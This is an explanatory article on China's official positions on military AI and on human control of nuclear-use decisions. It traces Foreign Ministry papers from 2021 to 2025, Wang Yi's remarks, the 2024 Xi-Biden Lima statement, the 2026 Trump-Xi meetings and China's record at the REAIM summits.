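# Wang Yi and China's position on military AI and human control of nuclear weapons

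## What have Wang Yi and China's Foreign Ministry said about military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from software that sorts satellite pictures to drones that pick their own targets. China's government has published positions on it since December 2021, mostly through its Foreign Ministry, and has repeatedly asked that weapons using AI stay under human control. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and then US President Joe Biden endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (The News International, 2026). The Foreign Ministry's main papers on military AI contain the general demand for human control but not this nuclear principle.

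Wang Yi has led the ministry for most of this period. He was foreign minister from 2013 to the end of 2022 and took the post again in July 2023. He also sits on the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people near the top of the Communist Party. He was foreign minister when China submitted its first paper on military AI. A week later, he gave a keynote speech as State Councilor and Foreign Minister, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Wang Yi Attends and Addresses the Symposium on the International Situation* (2021). As head of the ministry, he is responsible for the paper, but its sentences are not quotations from him.

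Human control means a requirement that people, not an AI system, make a given decision or be able to stop it. The documents differ on which decisions this covers and how much control it requires. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A decision-support system gathers, sorts or recommends information for a commander but gives no orders. Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. A rule about weapons can leave out much of that system. For example, people may fully control a missile while software produces the warning that persuades a leader to fire it.

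Beijing states its views in several forms, which carry different weight. The ministry writes position papers for international bodies and submits them in China's name. Other governments can quote these papers back to China, but they are not legally binding. A minister's speech shows what a senior official chose to stress to a particular audience. Spokespeople answer journalists, often by applying settled phrases to the day's news. On 16 November 2026, a reporter asked ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面). The ministry had made the same objection to ideological lines in its military AI paper almost five years earlier. A readout is a government's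 published summary of a diplomatic meeting, and each side writes its own.

### The 2021 position paper

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, groups its requests under eight headings. China submitted it in Geneva on 13 December 2021, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called the paper China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

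| Heading | What China asks of states |
|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop and use military AI prudently, seek no absolute military advantage, and avoid miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance |
| Military policies | Never use military AI to start a war, pursue hegemony or undermine another country's sovereignty and territory |
| Law and ethics | Keep new weapons within international humanitarian law, reduce collateral casualties, prevent misuse and observe national or regional ethical norms |
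| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, secure AI data and restrict its military use |
| Research and development | Show self-restraint, keep the necessary human-machine interaction through a weapon's whole life, hold humans finally responsible and train operators |
| Risk management and control | Regulate by tier and category, avoid premature use of technologies with serious consequences and limit proliferation |
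| Rules-making | Work through open, multilateral talks toward a universal international regime |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries govern AI, remove barriers to technology and avoid stretching the notion of national security |

The ministry asks all countries, "especially major countries", to show restraint. Presenting the paper, Li told the conference more bluntly that great powers in particular should hold back in developing AI weapon systems, according to the South China Morning Post article *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. China is a major country too, so the request covers its own forces. The ministry does not ask anyone to stop. In the part on military policies, it assumes that countries will go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defense, and it leaves each of them to judge when an advantage has become "absolute".

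The wording on human control is firmer. "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", the ministry wrote, and "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". This makes control a requirement but only obliges states to try to ensure suspension, so a government whose drone flies out of radio range could argue that it had complied. The ministry did not define which systems are "relevant". It also did not specify whether a person must approve each attack or may set the area, time and type of target beforehand and let the weapon find the targets.

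Under the principle that humans are the "final subject of responsibility", people are accountable for an attack and cannot blame the machine. But the principle leaves open whether a human or a machine decides to attack, because a commander can bear full responsibility for a strike on a target he or she never saw.

The text does not mention nuclear weapons, partly because the convention deals with conventional arms. The ministry did write of "strategic miscalculation" and "global strategic balance and stability", phrases from nuclear diplomacy that diplomats would associate with nuclear forces. But it did not call for a rule that a person must make the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

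### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

Seven months later China became more specific. In a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, the People's Republic of China (2022) proposed to divide autonomous weapons into an unacceptable class, which states would prohibit, and an acceptable class, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least these characteristics:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
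- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire execution of a task;
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what humans expected.

China suggested that states could consider a legal ban on weapons with all five, modeled on the convention's protocol against blinding lasers. This went further than the ministry had in 2021, when it did not propose outlawing any class of weapon.

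The ban covers only weapons that meet all of its criteria, so missing any one of them exempts a weapon. A drone that finds and destroys armored vehicles with no operator involved is exempt if someone could call it off by radio. A drone that nobody can recall is exempt if it attacks only radar transmitters, because it is not indiscriminate. Any weapon whose makers freeze its software before launch is also exempt, because it cannot evolve. The ban therefore applies only to machines that kill indiscriminately, cannot be stopped and change their own abilities. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks under the rule of distinction, which requires fighters to tell soldiers from civilians.

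Under China's proposal, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous provided that they are always under human control, comply with humanitarian law and "can be suspended by human beings at any time". The ability to suspend a weapon is a requirement here, not just something to work towards. Each country would choose its own safeguards for acceptable weapons according to its national situation. Some weapons fall into neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable class, such as a radar-hunting drone that nobody can recall, and China proposed no rule for them.

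China also wanted to limit the talks to weapons with a lethal payload, and it argued that autonomy outside the "killing chain", as in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern. That limit would exclude much decision-support software, such as a program that picks out a building for a human crew to bomb, because the software carries no payload itself.

The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the first paper as "gibberish" and objected that it did not restrict machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The article also noted that the United States had no law against such weapons either. It quoted the paper's passage on law and ethics but left out the sentence on human control and suspension, which is the closest the text comes to a limit. The objection mostly holds even with that sentence included,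 because a state can describe a weapon that selects its own targets as "under human control".

A position paper is meant to open a negotiation, which is the best reply to these complaints. The Indian think tank Takshashila, in its summary *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, read the proposal as a call for countries to debate and perhaps give up the weaponization of AI, and as a sign that China wants to look like a responsible international player. Megha Pardhi, an analyst quoted by The Next Web, suspected that Beijing was worried about falling behind its rivals. None of these motives would make the proposal insincere, since a country that fears losing a race has good reason to want limits on it. China returned in 2022 with definitions and a possible treaty, which partly answers the complaint about vagueness. But the complaint about freedom to build remains,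 because China now said openly that highly autonomous weapons could be acceptable and that general prohibitions might undermine countries' legitimate defense.

### The documents of 2025

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded to a UN General Assembly request for states' views on military AI. Its submission, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), is the only one of the seven AI documents listed on the ministry's page *Artificial Intelligence Issues* with the military in its title. Under a new slogan, a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI", the ministry repeated that humans are ultimately responsible and that relevant weapon systems must be under human control. It also proposed testing and assessing systems by level of risk. The submission does not mention China's earlier call for the ability to suspend a weapon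 at any time, but the ministry did not withdraw that call, and the submission refers to the 2021 paper with approval.

The submission also does not mention nuclear weapons. This time the omission is harder to explain by the forum's scope, which covered AI in the military domain as a whole. Xi and Biden had endorsed the principle of human control of nuclear weapons five months earlier, so the ministry could have repeated that agreed language here.

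In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published a longer document on behalf of the whole government, the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It covers nuclear policy and military AI in separate chapters, so it is the best test of whether Beijing would link the two in writing. On AI, it goes a little further than the ministry had. The office wrote that "human primacy must be upheld", that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war, and that human control serves to prevent "unauthorized actions". It also declared that China does not and will not engage in an AI arms race, and added in the same sentence that China is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning the use of AI in the armed forces, not espionage.

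The nuclear chapter describes a highly centralized command under which units carry out the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. It refers to strict rules and technical means to prevent unauthorized or accidental launch. It also lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities that China is improving, areas where AI could plausibly be used. The chapter does not state that humans and not AI must decide on nuclear use, though such a statement would have fitted easily there. Readers can infer this principle, since the orders come from a commission made up of people and the AI chapter demands human control of "all relevant weapons systems". But the inference covers only the weapons and the orders to use them, not software that might advise the people giving those orders.

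At a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres stressed that any decision on nuclear use "must rest with humans — not machines", according to the UN summary of the meeting. China's representative, Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, called for cooperation to keep AI under human control and to prevent lethal autonomous weapons, according to *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. That article is a repost of a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, so it is a weak source for his exact words. If the report is right, he sounded stricter about autonomous weapons than China's 2022 working paper.

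China's sharpest language on algorithms in war comes from the Ministry of National Defense. On 11 March 2026, a journalist asked its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang answered that human primacy must be upheld and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", as Xinhua reported in *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, published by The Truth International, adds that he criticized the growing role of algorithms in combat planning, warned that letting them determine life and death could erode accountability, and brought up the film *The Terminator*. These remarks touch on decision-support systems, which the Foreign Ministry's papers barely mention. But Jiang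 was criticizing American practice, and he announced no matching limit on what Chinese commanders may use.

### Wang in his own voice

Wang made his clearest statement on human control on 25 September 2024, at a UN meeting on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. He said China was improving its laws and regulations and "making sure that AI is always under human control". His speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), concerns infrastructure, training and access for developing countries. He did not mention weapons, and came closest to discussing security between states when he warned that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony.

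The ministry's readout of the same event, *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024), came out four days before the full speech. In the speech, Wang tied human control to work already under way on laws. The readout omits the laws and contains only a promise that China "will" ensure human control. It also omits his warning against erecting walls and decoupling. These differences are inconsequential, but they show why a readout is a poor basis for arguing over a speaker's exact words, even when the speaker's own staff wrote it.

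Wang returned to the theme on 23 October 2026, when he met John L. Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas L. Friedman in Xiongan, a new city south of Beijing. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that China and the United States have the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together and to keep its development under human control. It quotes him directly on guarding against risks and discussing "globally applicable rules and standards". This time he addressed the relationship between the two nuclear powers, but he again spoke about AI in general.

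Wang has said little about AI in his major reviews of foreign policy. In *Riding the Trend of the Times with A Strong Sense of Responsibility* (2024), he reviewed the year a month after Xi and Biden met in Lima. His account of the meeting centered on seven lessons Xi had drawn and four red lines Xi had set, and he praised the two countries for supporting each other's UN resolutions on AI. A year later, in *Opening up New Horizons for Major-Country Diplomacy with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), he mentioned AI once, to promote China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He took 21 questions at his annual press conference on 8 March 2026, and the Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2026), contains no question or answer about AI. Jiang made his remarks on algorithms three days later.

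A search of these texts found no statement by Wang himself on AI and nuclear weapons. One may exist elsewhere, most likely in his press conferences of March 2024 and March 2025, his General Assembly speeches or his briefing after the Lima meeting. Without such a statement, the claim that Wang has called for human control of nuclear weapons relies on combining his general remarks about AI with a sentence that Xi and Biden affirmed.

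## What have Chinese and American leaders agreed about human control?

Xi and Biden affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. China had never said this before, according to an article carried by The Public's Radio (2024), and American officials had been asking for it since at least that spring.

### Before Lima

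Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, met Wang in Beijing in April 2024 and discussed AI among many other subjects. Blinken said they had agreed that the two countries would hold their first bilateral talks on AI within weeks, to share views on managing its risks, Asia Financial reported using Reuters material. This is the clearest sign of Wang's own part in the run-up to the leaders' agreement, but the talks he agreed to were about AI in general. Nothing in Blinken's account suggests that Wang offered a statement on nuclear weapons.

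In early May, Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, said publicly that the United States had already made a "clear and strong commitment" to keep its nuclear weapons entirely in human hands and "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to Asia Financial. Dean called such a declaration an important norm, a standard of behavior that states expect of one another. Making such a statement is much easier than accepting limits on weapons or giving inspectors access.

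The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement. Washington said afterward that its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government announced anything about nuclear weapons.

China was meanwhile avoiding separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control. The two countries had last met on the subject in November 2023, and a State Department spokesperson told the news site Semafor that Beijing had since "declined a follow-on meeting" and had not responded substantively to American proposals, Asia Financial reported. Washington wanted better crisis communications, lower tensions in space and advance notice of tests of strategic ballistic missiles. In February, China had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty among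 themselves against using nuclear weapons first.

The account of China's reluctance comes from the American side and concerns arms control in general. There is no evidence that Beijing objected to the principle of human control itself. That may be why the two governments could agree on this point while they made no progress on the rest. Unlike giving the United States notice of missile tests, endorsing human control did not require China to reveal anything about its forces.

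### Three accounts of one meeting

The two governments published three English texts on the Lima meeting, each with a short passage on AI. The White House issued a readout on the day of the meeting. The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and about three and a half hours later its spokesperson added a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

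| Point | White House readout | Foreign Ministry readout | Spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier dialogue on AI | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid and constructive" |
| Risks and safety of AI systems | Leaders affirmed the need to address risks and improve safety | Absent | Leaders affirmed the need to deal with risks and make AI safer |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Present | Present | Present |
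| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need to maintain it | Leaders "stressed" the need to maintain it | Leaders "affirmed" the need to maintain it |
| AI in the military field | Leaders stressed the need to weigh risks carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly | Absent | Leaders stressed the need to consider risks seriously and take a prudent and responsible attitude when developing it |

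The wording on nuclear weapons is the same in all three texts except for the verb, and "stressed" is if anything the stronger verb. Both Chinese texts attribute the sentence to the two presidents together, so the ministry was not just reporting Biden's words.

Beijing's first readout omits the sentence on military AI and the words on AI risks and safety. The spokesperson's overview listed both the nuclear point and the wider one among the "common understandings" reached in Lima, so the omission does not mean that Xi refused the wider one. The spokesperson introduced the overview as a chance to share "a bit more" about the meeting, which suggests that the ministry had shortened the first readout, though it is unclear why it cut those words.

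The sentence about nuclear weapons does not contain the word AI, but the surrounding passage on AI and Dean's request six months earlier make clear that it refers to AI. Quoted alone, it could equally be read as a promise to keep launch orders away from any automatic device, including simple electronic ones that long predate modern AI.

Wang witnessed the agreement, and his ministry published it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry lists him and Cai Qi, a member of the party's top leadership, as the two officials who attended with Xi.

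### What kind of commitment it is

Xi and Biden did not sign a treaty or, as far as the public record shows, any other joint document. International law can hold a state to a promise made outside a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court required a clear intention to be bound, and it is hard to find one in a statement that two leaders "affirmed the need" for human control. If one country let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the other could accuse it of bad faith but would have a weak legal case.

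Neither government defined its terms. "Human control" could mean that a leader studies the evidence and decides, or that an officer has a few seconds to approve what a computer recommends. They also did not say whether "the decision" includes the warnings and advice that come before it. The texts do not provide for inspections, exchanges of information or a body to hear complaints. The word "maintain" implies that both governments believed humans were already in control, so neither had to change anything to comply.

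Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the statement was an important first step for two nuclear powers in addressing a long-term strategic risk, according to The Public's Radio. On this view, the statement's vagueness matters less because its purpose was to settle a principle before either side had a reason to break it. Further steps were still needed, and those fell to Donald Trump, who took office in January 2025.

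### Beijing and Washington in 2026

Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026 and decided to build what the Chinese side calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". They also reached some understanding on AI. On 24 July the ministry's spokesperson Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to the Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). In his reported answer, Lin did not say what the consensus was, so the answer is not evidence that Trump and Xi renewed the Lima statement.

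They met again at the White House on 24 September, with Wang present. Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together to prevent its misuse. He added that humans must keep control of the technology, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). In the same readout, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it and cooperate more. The headline of the Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts Xi urging safeguards with Trump resisting curbs.

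Wang told reporters after the visit that the two presidents had agreed to "make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms" and to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In the readout, Xi proposed both. Trump reportedly supported more dialogue, so it is reasonable for Wang to say they agreed on that, but the readout does not show Trump endorsing the point about misuse.

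The report of Wang's briefing does not include Xi's line on human control. That line and the one on misuse address different dangers. Misuse means a person using AI to do harm, such as a criminal using it to break into a bank. A rule on human control is meant to stop a government from letting AI make decisions that people should make, even when everyone involved means well. Two countries could cooperate closely against AI-assisted crime without limiting what their own armed forces delegate to software.

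Wang said that "fairness" between China and the United States includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". China had used similar language in its 2021 position paper, which asked states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. But Wang was describing the relationship as a whole and did not apply the phrase to weapons.

The American account of the Washington summit went further than the Chinese one on two points. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a new channel, whereas Xi and Wang had spoken of continuing a dialogue and using existing mechanisms. These may be two descriptions of the same thing. According to CBS News, the White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

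A journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about the new term two days after the summit. The spokesperson replied that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, and that all sides could keep discussing the matter and seek consensus, according to *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a Xinhua report on the Chinese military's news site. The reply was polite but did not confirm an agreement. The spokesperson said "artificial intelligence" throughout, and the ministry has used that term since.

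### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, just back from the trip, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Neither government had announced such an agreement in its account of the earlier summits. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

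If Bessent's account is accurate, it describes the broadest commitment on military AI that the two countries' leaders have made. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no leader has made since 1945. Bessent's version would also cover conventional war, where armed forces already use AI.

The wording is looser than in Lima, however. Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", and someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by watching a screen while software assigns targets. He also described the rule's scope inconsistently, applying it at one point to "any" military decision made by AI and at another only to "major" actions. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under this last version, a general could order an offensive and leave every strike to autonomous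 weapons. Nobody has defined "major", and Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

The Chinese readout does not confirm Bessent's account. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is Xi's own appeal and does not mention armed forces. The only agreement the readout reports is to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship.

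Xinhua's fuller Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has no passage on military AI either. It records that Wang attended and includes a proposal by Trump, missing from the English text, for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能). Xinhua used the American term when reporting Trump's words and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's, so the two sides were still using different terms two months after Washington.

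Trump gave a third version on 20 November, when he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's Chinese service in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). This supports Bessent on one point, that the meeting produced some agreement on AI. But Trump spoke of rules still to be written, and the reported remark does not mention the military. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the day before, seems to conflict with this, although a president can reject global regulation and still want rules between two countries.

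A search found no Chinese confirmation or denial of Bessent's claim. At the Foreign Ministry's press conference on Monday, 23 November, the first working day after Bessent's interview, reporters asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun about Shenzhen several times, but only about the separate summit with Russia, including whether the leaders had discussed Ukraine. Guo answered that China had already "released information" on that summit (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026). The ministry may have addressed Bessent's claim on another occasion.

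China's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong. After Lima, Beijing's first readout left out the sentence on military AI, but the spokesperson confirmed it the same morning. An agreement that AI should not start a major operation by itself would also fit what China has said since 2021, so Beijing would have little reason to object. But for the same reason, China could let an inaccurate American claim stand without harming itself.

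The episode over "super intelligence" is a reason for caution, because there too American officials announced an agreement that the Chinese side did not confirm when asked. Bessent may have heard Xi's general appeal for human control and some approving words from Trump, and turned them into a rule about military operations. He runs the Treasury, and he brought up the agreement in an interview that also covered trade and chip exports, where precise wording on weapons was not his main concern. Both governments published matching texts of the Lima statement, whereas the Shenzhen understanding is known from what one American official said on television, and it is best described as his account until Beijing publishes something similar. The action plan would be an obvious place to do so. Trump and Xi are also due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

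### The declaration with Russia

Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first three-way meeting of the countries' leaders. Unlike Xi's meetings with American presidents, this one produced a joint text. Beijing published it as the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House released it as the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

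Three of the declaration's four numbered paragraphs deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the limits of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. AI does not appear in the text.

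Leaders still treat the sentence about nuclear war as settled language, even though it has no legal force and the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that first agreed on it, no longer exists. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it in Geneva in 1985, and the five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022. Xi had already endorsed the Lima statement, it was American policy under Biden, and Dean had asked Russia for a matching commitment in 2024. The statement could have gained the same kind of standing in Shenzhen, but the three leaders chose the older sentence instead.

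The declaration omits the Lima statement but does not cancel it. The declaration is very short, and the three governments may have kept to points that needed little negotiation. They could also discuss AI later in the promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but nothing in the text indicates that they will. The declaration also does not commit Russia to the principle that China and the United States affirmed in Lima.

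Wang briefed the press on the meeting the same day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You could certainly call it a peace summit," and reports that he described the declaration as instrumental in addressing global challenges and maintaining peace. According to a much longer Chinese report of the briefing, *中方如何评价中俄美元首会晤，王毅回应* (2026), he said the heart of the declaration was safeguarding world peace and promoting strategic stability among major powers. He promised that China would carry out what the leaders had agreed and stay in touch with Russia and the United States at working level.

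The Chinese report does not mention the paragraph on nuclear war or the dialogue that is supposed to follow from it. It mentions AI only as a subject of the APEC meetings, where Wang spoke of jobs, public services and digital infrastructure. On the bilateral meeting with Trump, it reports only Wang's statement that Xi gave new strategic guidance on putting the relationship into practice. Wang briefed the press at length on the results of Shenzhen on the day that Xi and Trump supposedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his reported remarks do not mention the agreement.

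## Why did China back the first summit document on military AI but not the next two?

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023 so that governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups could discuss how armed forces should use AI. China endorsed the document from the first summit but declined to endorse those from the second and third. A search found no statement by a Chinese official explaining either refusal, so every explanation is partly an inference. The most likely explanation is that the documents moved from general principles toward specific practices and disclosures, while China wanted any rules to come from the United Nations. A sentence about nuclear weapons may have added to China's reluctance in 2024, but it cannot explain the refusal in 2026 because the drafters had dropped it by then.

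REAIM is a series of summits, each with a different main host. Endorsing a summit document is a political act with no legal force, and none of the three documents provides for inspections or penalties. A state can add its name after the summit ends. An endorsement mainly gives other governments a text to quote if the state later acts against it.

### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch foreign and defense ministries organized the first summit, with South Korea as co-host, and about 2,000 delegates attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states that endorsed the summit document, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while press reports at the time gave more than 60.

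In the 25-point Call to Action, REAIM (2023) affirmed that humans should remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI. It invited states to write national strategies and share good practice. It also recognized that armed forces could fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly, and could cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing. The text does not limit any weapon or mention nuclear weapons. Human rights experts and academics complained that it ignored AI-guided drones and "slaughter bots" that could kill without human intervention, according to iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*.

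China conceded nothing by endorsing the Call to Action. Its 2021 position paper had already called for weapons to be under human control, which is firmer than anything in the Call to Action. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that China recommended working through the UN at the summit, while the United States put forward its own framework. China therefore endorsed the document even though it had publicly stated its preference for the UN.

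The change of foreign minister explains little of China's shift. Qin Gang held the post when China backed the first document in February 2023, and Wang held it during both later refusals. But Wang was already running the Communist Party's foreign affairs office at the time of the first summit, and he outranked Qin.

### Seoul, September 2024

About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the second document, the Blueprint for Action. Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that China was among roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not support the document. The Netherlands co-hosted the summit with South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom, and its defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Lee that the first summit had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards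 action".

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) was more specific than the first summit document. It singles out several uses of AI, including weapons, combat decision-support systems and cyber operations. It rules out transferring responsibility to machines and calls for human judgment and control over the use of force. It also encourages legal reviews, testing and information sharing between states.

Two passages in the Blueprint would have been awkward for Beijing. One calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors". The Blueprint adds that such measures should not undermine fair access to AI for other purposes, but China was already objecting to American restrictions on its AI industry and could have seen the passage as support for them. The other passage acknowledges several existing initiatives, including the declaration on military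 AI that Washington had launched in 2023. Lee reported that South Korean officials also planned to use the Blueprint as the basis for raising military AI at the UN General Assembly that October. By endorsing it, China would have helped make a text from outside the UN the starting point for talks inside it. No Chinese official is known to have raised any of these points, so they are only possible grounds for China's refusal.

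The Blueprint also calls it "especially crucial" that people stay involved in, and keep control of, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. This resembles the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action.

The Lima statement, issued two months after the Seoul Blueprint, mentions only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Blueprint also covers what happens before and after that decision.

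| Step | Lima statement | Blueprint for Action |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and software assess whether an attack is under way | Not clearly covered | Covered where critical |
| Staff or software prepare options for the leader | Not clearly covered | Covered where critical |
| The leader decides | Covered | Implied |
| People or machines pass on the order and launch the weapons | Not clearly covered | Covered where critical |

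Suppose a program mistakes sunlight reflected off clouds for a missile launch, nobody checks the result, and a president orders a strike because of it. A government could argue that this complied with the Lima statement, because the president made the decision. It would be much harder to argue that it complied with the Seoul sentence, because no human controlled the warning that informed the decision. Even then, the government could argue that the warning wasn't "critical", the word the Seoul sentence uses, because other sensors would have caught the mistake.

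In September, China declined the Blueprint, a 20-point document containing a wide nuclear sentence. In November, it affirmed a narrower sentence with the United States. News reports obscured this difference. Fortune (2024), carrying an Agence France-Presse story, replaced the Blueprint's words about informing and executing decisions with an ellipsis. GZERO Media (2024) cut the same words and described the Blueprint as a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control", which goes beyond the text. Readers of either report could easily conclude that China had accepted the same commitment it rejected two months earlier.

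### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 had endorsed its document, Pathways to Action, by the close, but China and the United States had not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. China did endorse the document from the first summit, in The Hague, though the article gives the impression that it stayed out of both earlier ones. The number of endorsers had risen to 40 by late February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. Three of the 45 have nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom.

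Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice. Its 28 paragraphs invite states to test systems against defined uses, keep audit trails, report incidents and appoint a national official for responsible military AI. Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgment. States should also consider sharing information on their policies and on how they review new weapons, and explore visits to relevant facilities. Both suggestions are voluntary and apply only as far as national security allows.

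The document dropped the Seoul sentence on nuclear weapons. The closest remaining provision is a suggestion to consider crisis communications to prevent unintended escalation. The document also never uses the phrase "human control", China's most frequent demand, although a commission of experts that grew out of the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorize nuclear use. RSIS, a Singapore research school, found the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That outside judgment does not explain why the United States had accepted the Seoul sentence 17 months earlier.

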